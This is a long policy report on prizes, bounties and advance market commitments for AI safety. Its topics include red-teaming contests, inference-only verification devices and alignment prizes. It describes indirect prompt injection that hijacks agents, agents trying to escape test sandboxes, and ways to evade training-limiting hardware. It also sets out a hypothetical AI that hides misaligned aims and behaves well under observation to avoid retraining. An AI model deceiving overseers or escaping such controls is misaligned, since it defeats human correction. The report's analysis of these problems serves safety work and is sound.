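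The researchers therefore looked for a precise substitute. They conjectured that some method always beats random trials by enough to keep its total squared error finite. Suppose someone estimates an average with one random trial, then with two, then with three, and adds up the squared errors. The expected squared errors shrink in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 14 times the first error after a million terms and 21 times after a billion. If a better method's squared errors shrank as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, their sum would stay below 1.65 times the first.

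In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. The center had worked on the topic for about six months, used around a person-year of effort and was about to publish. The researchers now think that effort was a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

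A prize for proving the conjecture would have paid nothing for this counterexample. Yet the counterexample was valuable because it led the center to stop prioritizing a line of research that was unlikely to succeed. A prize for a theorem should therefore also pay for a disproof.

Even a proof might not have given the center what it wanted. Methods that spread their trial inputs evenly often beat random trials in the way the conjecture required, but they are not mechanistic. An AI system told to search for methods with the formal property could have returned one of these, which would not have helped anyone understand the network.

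Choosing a theorem that matters for safety is the hard part, and a proof checker cannot help with it. A theorem may describe an idealised system that differs from real ones in an important way, or leave out the danger people care about most. Since finding the counterexample, Hilton and colleagues have put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems. A funder could similarly pay salaries to people who formulate good questions, and reserve prizes for questions that have survived their scrutiny.

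### Why a flaw is easier to buy than its absence

A bounty on failures is much simpler to specify than a prize for safety, because a single example proves that a system can fail, while tests can't prove that it never will. The funder lists the outcomes that count, and the claimant demonstrates one. For example, if someone reports that an AI agent can be led to send a customer's private files to a stranger, the developer can repeat the steps in a test account to check.

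In the first half of 2023, Rethink Priorities studied how such bounties might work for AI. Software companies' bounties for security flaws had attracted roughly one participant for every $50 in prizes. The 22 highest earners on HackerOne, a website that runs these bounties, had each made more than $1 million. Rethink Priorities expected AI bounties to achieve less, because developers can often fix a security flaw quickly but may not be able to do the same for a flaw in an AI model's behaviour.

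It recommended three designs, in this order of preference.

| Who runs the programme | What earns a payment | Who can take part | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent testing organisation | Showing a dangerous ability beyond those that testers had already found | Anyone | $1 million |
| The AI company | Convincing an expert panel that a problem deserves attention | Anyone | $10,000 |
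| The AI company, with outside security experts | A broad range of failures in a private system | Invited people only | $100,000 |

The study estimated that a trial would cost between $50,000 and $500,000 and take one to six months of a manager's time. Its preferred design sets an objective threshold in advance, so the organisers have less to judge. The design also keeps the company that built the system from deciding alone whether a flaw is serious enough to pay for.

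OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 shows what can go wrong when a prize has no clear threshold. OpenAI asked for feedback about harmful or problematic answers, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credit for its services. A panel chose the winners on criteria such as novelty. One researcher thought that no entry taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, although some added examples of problems they already knew about. The researcher blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for a collection of examples of the same flaw.

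The prizes were also small, averaging less than $7 in credit per entry ($10,000 across 1,500 entries), so few people could have justified more than a few minutes' work. But Rethink Priorities' interviews with experts suggest that even with larger rewards, a single report will seldom make a system much safer. The company learns more from seeing which kinds of failure people report most often, since that shows where a defence would help most.

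A bounty that pays only for reports kept private can also hide problems from the public, because it gives people who would have published a striking failure a reason to keep quiet. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends announcing a disclosure policy in advance and, in its preferred design, publishing every report that is safe to publish. It also warns that paying people to look for dangerous abilities could spread knowledge of them. It suggests reviewing each year how much access the public should have, and ending the bounties if AI systems become too dangerous to test this way.

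### Gray Swan's contest for AI agents

Such programmes have become more common since then. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, opened a public website in 2024 where people can win money by getting AI models to break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's largest contest began on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November.

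The contest covers indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI agent. AgentDojo tests the same kind of attack. An injection succeeds only if the agent does something it shouldn't, so the organisers can often decide a claim by checking what the agent did.

All tests take place in simulated environments, which Gray Swan monitors for agents trying to escape. Participants may use their own AI agents, but a person must direct each one. Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent's misbehavior.

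The public contests use only models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and it vets the participants and has them sign confidentiality agreements. These private contests resemble the invitation-only design in Rethink Priorities' study and have the same drawback. The company may learn a great deal about its system, but outsiders cannot tell how many failures people found.

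### What it means when nobody reports a failure

A period without valid reports is reassuring only if enough capable people were looking. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its system has a serious flaw, and that each person who searches for the flaw has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. If 100 people search and report nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 27 per cent. If only ten people search and report nothing, it falls to about 47 per cent.

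Sign-ups are a poor guide to how many people are searching for failures. About 15,000 people have joined Gray Swan's online community, but its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. Testing an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, which a lawyer from Melbourne did better than anyone else on the original site. A fall in reports could therefore mean that the systems have improved, that searchers have left, or both.

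People may also find a flaw and not report it because they can earn more by exploiting it, doubt that the company will pay, or discover that the rules exclude it. And if most of them search with the same AI tools, 100 people may all overlook the same flaw, which would make the 27 per cent figure too optimistic.

The time it takes to find a failure is more informative than whether anyone finds one. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, participants broke the safeguards of every company's models. Some openly available Chinese models failed within minutes, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's took many hours but usually failed within about a day. Fredrikson says AI companies have since made their models substantially more robust. If the same group needed an hour to break last year's model and needs 200 hours to break this year's, the new model is harder to attack, though still not safe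 against everyone.

A bounty programme could also plant flaws to test how well participants find them, as Jane Street and Patel did. If participants find nine of ten flaws planted in a test version of a system but no others, that is good evidence that few similar flaws remain. If they find only two of the ten, finding no others is weak evidence. This method works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones, and nobody knows how hard it would be to find a flaw that an advanced AI system was trying to conceal.

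## Which AI safety products an advance market commitment could buy

An advance market commitment pays for many units of the same product, so it needs a product that suppliers can make in quantity, a user who wants it, a price and a specification. Prizes and bounties instead pay for single results, such as the most accurate program or a newly reported flaw.

Two proposals from 2026 suggest candidates. Delaney proposes an AMC for a set number of devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. The June essay that complained about the lack of pull funding suggests separate AMCs for outside audits, secure computing clusters and interpretability tools, which help researchers understand what happens inside an AI system. Donors would top up the price of a qualifying tool when AI companies first used it. Neither proposal sets a price or a quantity.

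The table compares three of these candidates and a fourth, tools for verifying what a data centre has computed.

| Candidate | Units | Who wants it | Price | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that prevent training | One or more per rack of chips | Governments that want to restrict one another's data centres | Hardware costs give a rough guide | Training must slow by a set factor, but evasion is hard to rule out |
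| Tools for verifying computation | Hardware devices, plus software that anyone can copy | Governments, and companies with a claim to prove | Hardware costs give a rough guide | Precise for narrow claims |
| Audits | One per model or per year | Regulators, insurers and the public | Depends on the depth of the work | Easy for the procedure, hard for the quality |
| Interpretability tools | Software that anyone can copy | Researchers and developers | No obvious price per use | No accepted test |

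Interpretability tools are the weakest candidate. Software needs no factory, so an AMC has no production capacity to expand, and a top-up for each use is easy to exploit. Suppose donors add $90 whenever a company pays $10 to run a tool. The supplier could quietly refund the $10 and keep the $90, and the company could run the tool a million times without reading the results. It is also hard to specify what a tool must do to qualify, because even a test with known answers, like Poser, may not be valid. Delaney adds that the field may change direction within a year, which would leave the money tied to an approach researchers had abandoned.

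### Devices that let a data centre run models but not train them

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, wants governments to be able to restrict data centres to inference, which means running trained models. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends an agreement under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country would declare its data centres, and the whole world would pause new training runs, probably through "something like inference-only verification", according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

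In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, urges engineers to build "inference-only retrofit kits" for existing data centres and thinks companies should set up divisions to make them. The initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

One way to build such a device is to limit how fast a rack of AI chips can send data, since training needs far more communication than inference. A large training run uses many racks, which keep sending one another updates to the model. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, a full update is a million megabytes. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send it. A page of text would still take less than a thousandth of a second, so the rack could still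 be used to answer questions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which interconnect limits distinguished training from inference. The engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits the traffic of individual trays of chips.

A determined operator could respond by sending fewer and smaller updates. If a team compresses each update 100-fold and sends one after every five minutes of computing, each update takes about 17 minutes to send, so training takes a little over four times as long as normal. Without compression, it would take more than 300 times as long. Researchers have already developed training methods that send compressed updates only occasionally, although nobody knows how well these would work for the largest models.

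### Whether the target is close or distant

Estimates of when the technology could be ready are fairly optimistic. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates one to two years. Alexander wrote parts of the AI Futures Project's scenario and has recommended grants to organisations building the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI governance group, estimates that countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

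*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is more doubtful. Its author would be confident of slowing training substantially only with at least one of three safeguards: a way to account for more than 95 per cent of a data centre's computation, memory wipes every few minutes to erase any hidden training, or enough rechecking of outputs to cut the capacity for secret messages below 0.01 per cent. He or she knew of no prototype that met these thresholds. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet.

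A device that limits traffic is therefore a fairly close target, but one that can withstand a government's best engineers is still distant. Push funding has a clear role in developing the second. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million in total for work that includes prototyping secure bandwidth limiters, building enclosures to protect them from tampering, and trying to break them. A prize for a working prototype, which Delaney suggests as an alternative to an AMC, could come next. Paying for production capacity makes sense only after a design has survived serious attacks.

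### A hypothetical commitment in numbers

Suppose a design has reached that point, and a donor wants suppliers to be able to make enough devices for every new rack. The terms below are invented, but public figures give a rough idea of the scale. NVIDIA's *What is the real cost of running AI at scale* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies install nearly 1,000 NVIDIA racks a week, or about 50,000 a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices nearly 2,200 racks at just over $5.6 billion, or about $2.5 million each. A $10,000 device would add 0.4 per cent to the price of a rack.

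| Term | Hypothetical figure |
|---|---|
| Target capacity | 50,000 devices a year, one per rack |
| Length of supply contracts | Four years |
| Price cap | $10,000 a device, paid by the buyer |
| Top-up | $10,000 a device until a supplier's share runs out |
| Fund | $500 million, enough for 50,000 top-ups |
| Supplier's share | 1 per cent of the fund for every 500 devices a year it promises |
| End date | Unspent money returns to the donor after ten years |

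To qualify, a device would have to make training at least 100 times slower while letting models run at no less than 95 per cent of their normal speed. The 100-fold requirement follows from an estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that the two governments could locate at least 98.5 per cent of existing chips. With training slowed 100-fold, the located chips could do about 1 per cent of the training that all the world's chips could do before, while the hidden chips could do up to 1.5 per cent. Slowing the located chips much further would add little, but slowing them only tenfold would leave them a larger danger than the hidden chips.

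The adjudicator would give the full design to several teams of engineers and pay them to train a model despite the device, or to tamper with it unnoticed. Even if they all failed, someone else might succeed, so the contract should suspend top-ups whenever anyone finds a way around the device. This would protect the donor but increase the supplier's risk.

For example, a supplier that promises 20,000 devices a year has a claim on 40 per cent of the fund, or $200 million. Suppose it spends $250 million on development and a production line, and each device costs $8,000 to make. Its profit or loss, ignoring interest, then depends on how many devices people order over the four years.

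| Devices ordered | Sales | Top-ups | Total cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | $800 million | $200 million | $890 million | $110 million profit |
| 40,000 | $400 million | $200 million | $570 million | $30 million profit |
| 20,000 | $200 million | $200 million | $410 million | $10 million loss |
| None | None | None | $250 million | $250 million loss |

If orders are strong, the top-up keeps the supplier from losing money. Without it, the supplier would lose $90 million even after selling all 80,000 devices. But if no government or company installs the device, the donor owes nothing and the supplier loses everything it spent.

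That outcome is quite likely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of their plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Suppose the supplier sees a 20 per cent chance of full orders and otherwise expects none. To recover $250 million on average, it must earn $1.25 billion above production costs if the orders come. Ordinary sales would provide $160 million of this, so its top-ups would need to total $1.09 billion, and the whole fund would need to be about $2.7 billion. With a 5 per cent chance of orders, the fund would need to be about $12 billion.

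The donor could instead guarantee to buy the first year's 50,000 devices at $20,000 each, including the top-up. The supplier's worst loss would fall from $250 million to $10 million, but the donor would owe $1 billion even if every device stayed in a warehouse. The stockpile would have some value, since governments that suddenly reached an agreement could start installing devices at once. However, devices made for today's racks may not fit later ones.

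A cheaper arrangement would pay for a tested design now and delay the capacity contracts until a government was preparing to require the devices. If the design cost $30 million of the supplier's $250 million, only the $30 million would be at risk in the meantime. The disadvantage is that building the production line might take a year, and AI companies could do a great deal of training before the first devices arrived.

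### Who would buy a device that slows them down

A health ministry that pays part of the price of a vaccine wants the vaccine to work, but an AI company forced to install a device would want the cheapest one that meets the rule, and might gain if the device secretly let it keep training. The company's co-payment would therefore give the donor no evidence that the device was useful, and could even favour the worst design that passed the test.

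The government on the other side of the agreement is the party with a reason to insist on quality. The United States would want effective devices in Chinese data centres, and China would want them in American ones. If each government paid $2,000 of the $10,000 price for every device it approved for use in the other's data centres, the payment would again test the devices' value, because a government would be unlikely to pay for devices it thought its rival could defeat.

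The two governments would still have to agree on an adjudicator or each test the devices in their own laboratories. Friedman argues that even with verification, each side would have to trust the other's declarations, the inspectors and the rules for settling disputes.

Domestic rules could create demand sooner. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he suggests would reserve 80 per cent of a company's computing for serving customers and leave the rest for research and development. A company with 10,000 racks could show compliance by fitting devices to 8,000 of them. It would have some interest in a reliable device, since it would otherwise have to prove compliance in a more intrusive way.

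In most of these cases, a government decision creates the demand and an AMC can only prepare for it, whereas the pneumococcal programme could rely on Gavi as a buyer. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* argues that preparation can still be valuable. If leaders decide they need an agreement and have little time, whether they can verify one could depend on research already done.

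### Tools that verify what a data centre computed

Verification tools record evidence of how an operator uses its chips without restricting that use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a network tap to every wire between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The taps would calculate a short code, or hash, from all the data that passes through. Changing the data afterwards would change the code, so the operator could not replace its records without an auditor noticing. The auditor could later ask for the original data behind any code, and a secure facility would check it.

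MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system that repeats a random sample of the recorded computations. A small sample can be enough. If 1 per cent of an operator's records are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The system could also check whether an operator is running only approved models.

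Verification is easier to specify than safety because whether a particular output came from a particular model is a precise question, and a tool that answers it can be tested on cases where the adjudicator knows the truth. A funder could buy secure network taps in quantity, as it could devices that prevent training. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists large-scale manufacturing among the unresolved problems and recommends starting with a demonstration of an inference-only retrofit.

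Some AI companies may want such tools for their own reasons. Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* suggests a developer could prove, without revealing secrets, that its model had passed certain safety tests. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would reliably link an output to the model that produced it. A hospital could use this to confirm it was getting the model the developer had tested and not a cheaper substitute.

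A commercial buyer for tools that confirm which software a chip is running makes an AMC more workable but less necessary, since companies might pay for the tools without a donor. Some chips already have features that can do this, but users must trust the chip's manufacturer, which an American hospital may accept but the Chinese government probably would not. Donors could therefore leave the commercial version to the market and pay only for tools that rivals could use without trusting each other's suppliers.

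### Audits and the problem of a lenient supplier

Audits already have buyers. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

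These promises create demand for auditors, but not necessarily for thorough ones. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The demand may also be temporary, though the White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An audit firm deciding whether to train 100 specialists would want to know whether demand for them will last three years.

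A top-up would do little to improve quality, because the fee is small compared with what an audit can cost the company. Suppose a strict auditor is likely to delay a new model by a month, and the delay would cost $500 million. If strict and lenient auditors both charge $5 million, the company would have a strong reason to choose the lenient one even if a donor paid the strict one's entire fee. Auditors know this, so even those who start with high standards have a reason to relax them.

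*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the American energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI assessors may also own shares in the companies they examine or hope to work for them later.

They propose a fund to which all the leading AI companies contribute. The fund, rather than the company being assessed, would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. Each company would pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, then about $10 million to $50 million. Spending has since grown quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters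 this year, and 0.05 per cent of that would be $335 million.

The fund would choose its suppliers and pay them regardless of what they found, so it would not be an AMC. This makes sense for audits, because paying only for favourable reports would encourage leniency, and paying only for flaws would encourage auditors to exaggerate small ones. But the fund could still promise long-term demand, as an AMC does. For example, it could commit to buying 60 audits a year for five years, at a fixed price, from any accredited firm, and assign them to companies at random. Firms could then hire and train staff without needing to please any particular AI company. To check quality, the fund could occasionally plant flaws in a test system and drop auditors who missed too many.

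Insurers might also want strict audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany, where more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie concede that insuring AI is harder, because one failure could cause damage around the world at once. Insurers would need clear liability laws before they had much reason to demand good audits.

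### Lobbying over the specification

Whoever writes the specification can decide which firms get paid and whether the product has any effect. In the retrofit example, raising the traffic limit from 10 to 100 megabytes a second would cut the time to send a full update from 28 hours to less than three. AI companies could honestly argue for the higher limit because generating video needs more traffic than generating text. But the higher limit would also help a company train in secret, and outsiders could not easily tell why a company had asked for it.

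Suppliers also have an interest in how the specification is written. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a retrofit meant to make it extremely inefficient to train models larger than today's largest. A specification that covered only larger models would suit that design, but it might not stop companies from using more reinforcement learning to improve models of the present size. Chip manufacturers would benefit from terms that accepted only features built into their own chips.

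A specification that sets the required slowdown but leaves the method to the supplier would give competing designs a fairer chance. The donor would still have to decide which kinds of training count. A pooled audit fund would face similar pressures. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to help set the requirements for assessors, along with academics and nonprofits. The companies have knowledge the fund needs, but they could use their influence to exclude the assessors they fear most.

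### Who could hold the money

In August 2026, the Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs pull funding, had a list of mechanisms totaling $10 billion to $12 billion ready for donors. The Center for Global Development published the list as a suggestion for philanthropists made rich by AI.

| Mechanism | Size |
|---|---|
| Universal COVID-19 vaccine | $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion |
| Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs | About $3.5 billion |
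| New uses for generic drugs against common American diseases | About $1 billion per drug and disease |
| Vaccine to reduce methane from livestock | About $700 million |
| Tests for severe infections in newborns | $60 million |
| New uses for existing drugs against neglected diseases | $30 million to $50 million per drug and disease |
| Sensors for safe drinking water | About $12 million |

The list contains no AI safety product, but it shows how large a commitment can be before its designers doubt that anyone will pay. The Accelerator never tried to raise the $3.5 billion for the antivirals because it seemed too much, despite an estimated benefit of $1,000 per dollar spent. The hypothetical retrofit fund would be nearly as large if suppliers thought they had only a 20 per cent chance of getting orders.

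The center also proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to standardise contracts, hold the money, arrange independent verification and make payments. The World Bank and similar development banks could host AMCs for products that help poor countries. Many other commitments fall outside these banks' mandates or are too small to justify their own trust fund. Donors can fund the mechanisms on the current list without an AMC bank, but one would make later mechanisms easier to launch.

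An AMC for retrofit devices would need such a body more than most AMCs. The body would have to hold $500 million for up to ten years, hire engineers to attack each design, and decide whether a newly discovered weakness should stop the payments. AI companies and their shareholders might have provided much of the money, so it would need the power to enforce terms that its donors disliked. The center leaves open who should host the bank. American and Chinese officials would both have to accept the devices, and each side would find it hard to trust a host in the other's country.

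## The case for a very large prize for solving alignment

The ELK contest paid $274,000 in prizes for ideas about one part of alignment. Several people have proposed offering millions or billions of dollars for solving alignment itself.

| Proposal | Purse | What would win | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question on an online forum, 2022 | Millions or billions of dollars | Solving the whole problem | Not stated |
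| Online proposal, amended in 2024 | At least $10 million | A technique that an AI company uses for three months with no apparent misalignment | Three judges |
| Essay calling for pull funding, June 2026 | More than $100 million | A hard, clear target, not yet chosen | Not stated |
| Delaney, July 2026 | Perhaps billions of dollars | Solving alignment | A diverse panel of safety researchers |

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, once asked what alignment result would be worth a $1 billion prize. In a passage quoted in *If there was a millennium equivalent prize for AI alignment*, he expected funders to be keen on a well-designed prize. He also expected it to take a lot of work to define the result, promote the contest, guide entrants and judge their entries.

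Supporters see a grand prize as a cheap offer. If someone solves alignment, the donor has spent the money extremely well, and if nobody does, the donor can spend it on something else. One person who replied to the forum question saw no downside at all. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Capable people outside the field will switch to alignment for enough money or fame.
2. People will recognise a solution when it arrives.
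3. The payment will come soon enough to influence what people do now.
4. The contest will do little harm along the way.

### Whether money brings in new people

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) argues that money can motivate even people who seem not to care about it. A leading mathematician may not want a bigger house but might like to found an institute or pay for other people's research. Large prizes have also attracted outsiders. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs prizes, cites a study by Kay that classed 18 of the 26 Ansari XPRIZE teams as unconventional, meaning they did not traditionally work in the field.

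The people who know most about training AI systems, however, already earn a great deal. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost of Anthropic's staff at more than $100,000 per person per month. About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news site 36氪. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged $8.3 million. A $10 million prize would have paid its winner less than the $11 million that the average seller received.

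A few researchers can earn far more. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) describes reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive and an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that Meta was making offers. Meta denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

A prize also has to make up for the high chance of winning nothing. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers compete for ten years, with a 20 per cent chance that one of them wins at the end.

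| Purse | Average winnings per researcher | Per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2,000 | $200 |
| $100 million | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| $1 billion | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| $10 billion | $2 million | $200,000 |

Even the $10 billion prize would be worth, per entrant, only about a sixth of what Anthropic spends on an average employee. Entrants differ in ability, and some would overrate their chances, so a prize could attract more people than these averages suggest. But a larger prize would also draw more competitors, which would reduce each person's share. More entrants might still help the donor. Challenge Works describes an analysis of 9,661 software contests in which additional entrants reduced the average effort but improved the best result on highly uncertain problems.

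Inventors with better alternatives have ignored prizes before. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand awards offered by Britain's Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out patents instead. A professor with a secure salary gives up less by entering a contest than an AI company employee who resigns to do so, and a student may give up even less.

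In 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours estimating how much work a $1 billion alignment prize would attract. The researcher first guessed that the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prizes had drawn 7 million hours of research in about 20 years. An alignment prize that was a fortieth as attractive would draw 175,000 hours, at about $5,700 an hour. The researcher thought a $100 million prize might attract almost as much work, for $570 to $710 an hour. By comparison, a salaried researcher who costs $250,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $125 an hour.

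The estimate ignores the fact that the donor pays only if somebody wins. With a 20 per cent chance of success, the $100 million prize would cost as little as $114 an hour on average. But the estimate also ignores the fact that mathematicians would have spent many of those 7 million hours on such famous problems without a prize, so the prizes prompted less extra work than it assumes. The researcher later accepted that the Clay prizes were a poor comparison.

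Fame may attract people more effectively than cash. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) reviewed six studies of prize incentives. The results were mixed, but overall there was only a weak link between the size of a prize and the innovation that followed, and prestige seemed to matter more. Larger prizes don't reliably bring more fame either. The consultancy McKinsey found only a weak correlation between a prize's cash value and how often it appeared in online searches.

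The best evidence that fame changes what scientists work on comes from a study of 405 awards for past work, which Kudymowa and colleagues also describe. In the five to ten years after an award for work on a topic, 37 per cent more newcomers entered that topic than entered similar ones. However, these awards drew attention to topics in which someone had already succeeded, whereas with a prize for solving alignment there would be no success to publicise until someone won it.

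A personal invitation can also work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that he would need an absorbing technical problem to work on alignment. According to Colbourn, readers of his blog asked him what it would take, and he moved into the field after OpenAI's Jan Leike made him a serious offer. One reader of Delaney's essay thought that prize organisers also need to seek out entrants, give them quick feedback and reduce what they sacrifice by entering, and had seen some modest contests find more talent than lavish ones.

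A large prize could attract some academics and students, especially if respected scientists promoted it and organisers approached people individually. It would be much less likely to persuade well-paid AI company employees to leave their jobs.

### Whether anyone could recognise a solution

*Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* points out that judging finished work is usually easier than predicting which work will succeed. This favours prizes over grants, but only if judges can tell from the finished work whether it has succeeded.

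The $10 million proposal would use commercial adoption as the test. AI companies would agree in advance to pay for any new safety technique they used in a sufficiently advanced product for three months without apparent misalignment. Five companies might contribute $2 million each. They would be paying for techniques they had chosen to use, which is part of the appeal of a vaccine co-payment.

A prize awarded for three months of trouble-free operation could not distinguish an aligned system from one that hides its aims. Suppose two systems are trained with different techniques, and one is aligned while the other has aims its developers would reject. The second system expects them to retrain it if they find out, so it behaves well whenever someone might be watching. Neither causes any trouble for three months, and both techniques qualify for the prize. Judges who initially thought each technique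 was as likely to fail as to work should still think so, because either kind of system would have passed. Extending the test to a year would not help if the second system needed two years to find a safe opportunity to act.

The proposal accepts that three months without incident would not prove alignment. The companies would also have to report honestly which techniques they used and whether anything went wrong. The proposal argues that $2 million is too little to tempt a large company to lie, given the risk of bad publicity, but that argument would be weaker if the company owed $200 million.

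Delaney's panel would have to agree with high certainty that someone had solved alignment. This protects the donor, but it could make the prize very hard to win. If each of ten judges has an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a real solution, all ten will accept it only 11 per cent of the time. Requiring only eight votes raises the chance to 68 per cent. A false solution with a 30 per cent chance of fooling each judge would get eight votes only about once in 600 attempts.

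Real judges' mistakes would be correlated, because they read many of the same papers and an error that fools one may fool most of the others. They also persistently disagree about what makes alignment difficult. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* gives the example of Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent alignment researchers who could not agree on whether a plan called iterated distillation and amplification was promising. Under this plan, a person works with several copies of an AI system, developers train a new system to imitate the result, and the process repeats. The essay calls a grand prize that needs both men's approval "insufficiently legibly fair" to motivate 1,000 researchers.

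Another reply to the forum question suggested repeated tournaments. "Builders" would propose solutions, "breakers" would try to show why they fail, and judges would rank both groups. Entrants would learn which objections they had to answer, and the proposals might improve from one tournament to the next. But the winner would only be the proposal that breakers had found hardest to refute so far, as in the ELK contest. That might justify a modest award, but not $1 billion for a complete solution. Nobody has yet found a test for alignment as a whole that would justify paying that much.

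### Paying years later

A donor whose investments grow by 20 per cent a year needs to set aside only about $160 million today to pay a $1 billion prize in ten years. This is the best financial argument for a distant prize, although the investments might grow more slowly or lose value. The same $160 million could also pay about 650 researchers $250,000 each for a year, and their results would be available much sooner.

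The delay makes the prize less valuable to researchers. In the earlier example, a $1 billion purse was worth $20,000 for each year of work. If researchers would accept 10 per cent less for each year sooner they were paid, a ten-year delay reduces that value to less than $8,000. They would also need another income for those ten years.

The forum question acknowledges that the choice is harder if the donor has to reserve the money. Researchers have little reason to trust an unfunded promise for ten years, but a donor cannot spend reserved money on something more urgent. This restriction matters little if the donor had no plans to spend the money within ten years. A donor who expects powerful AI in four years gives up much more, since early research may be the most useful.

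Judges might not be able to confirm a solution until people had relied for some time on AI systems more capable than humans. If the solution failed, the researcher who proposed it might never collect the money or have any use for it. If it worked, AI might have made most goods so cheap that a personal fortune mattered much less. A researcher who expects either outcome has little financial reason to change jobs now. The hope of being remembered for solving the problem might still motivate some people.

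Delaney hopes that advanced AI will make it easier to judge entries by then. It could check proofs or repeat experiments. But judges who relied on an AI system to decide whether someone had solved alignment would first need to know that they could trust that system.

The $10 million proposal would pay somewhat sooner. It would accept entries for four years and offer smaller awards for techniques used in systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). If a technique also worked in a fully general system within another four years, its inventor could win again, though an early entrant might wait eight years for that larger payment.

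### Secrecy, computing power and more capable AI

A team hoping to win $1 billion for a complete solution has a strong reason to keep a partial solution secret. Without the contest, it might publish the idea to gain credit, and others could build on it or find flaws in it. Secrecy is especially harmful in a field with few experienced researchers, who could waste years repeating one another's failures.

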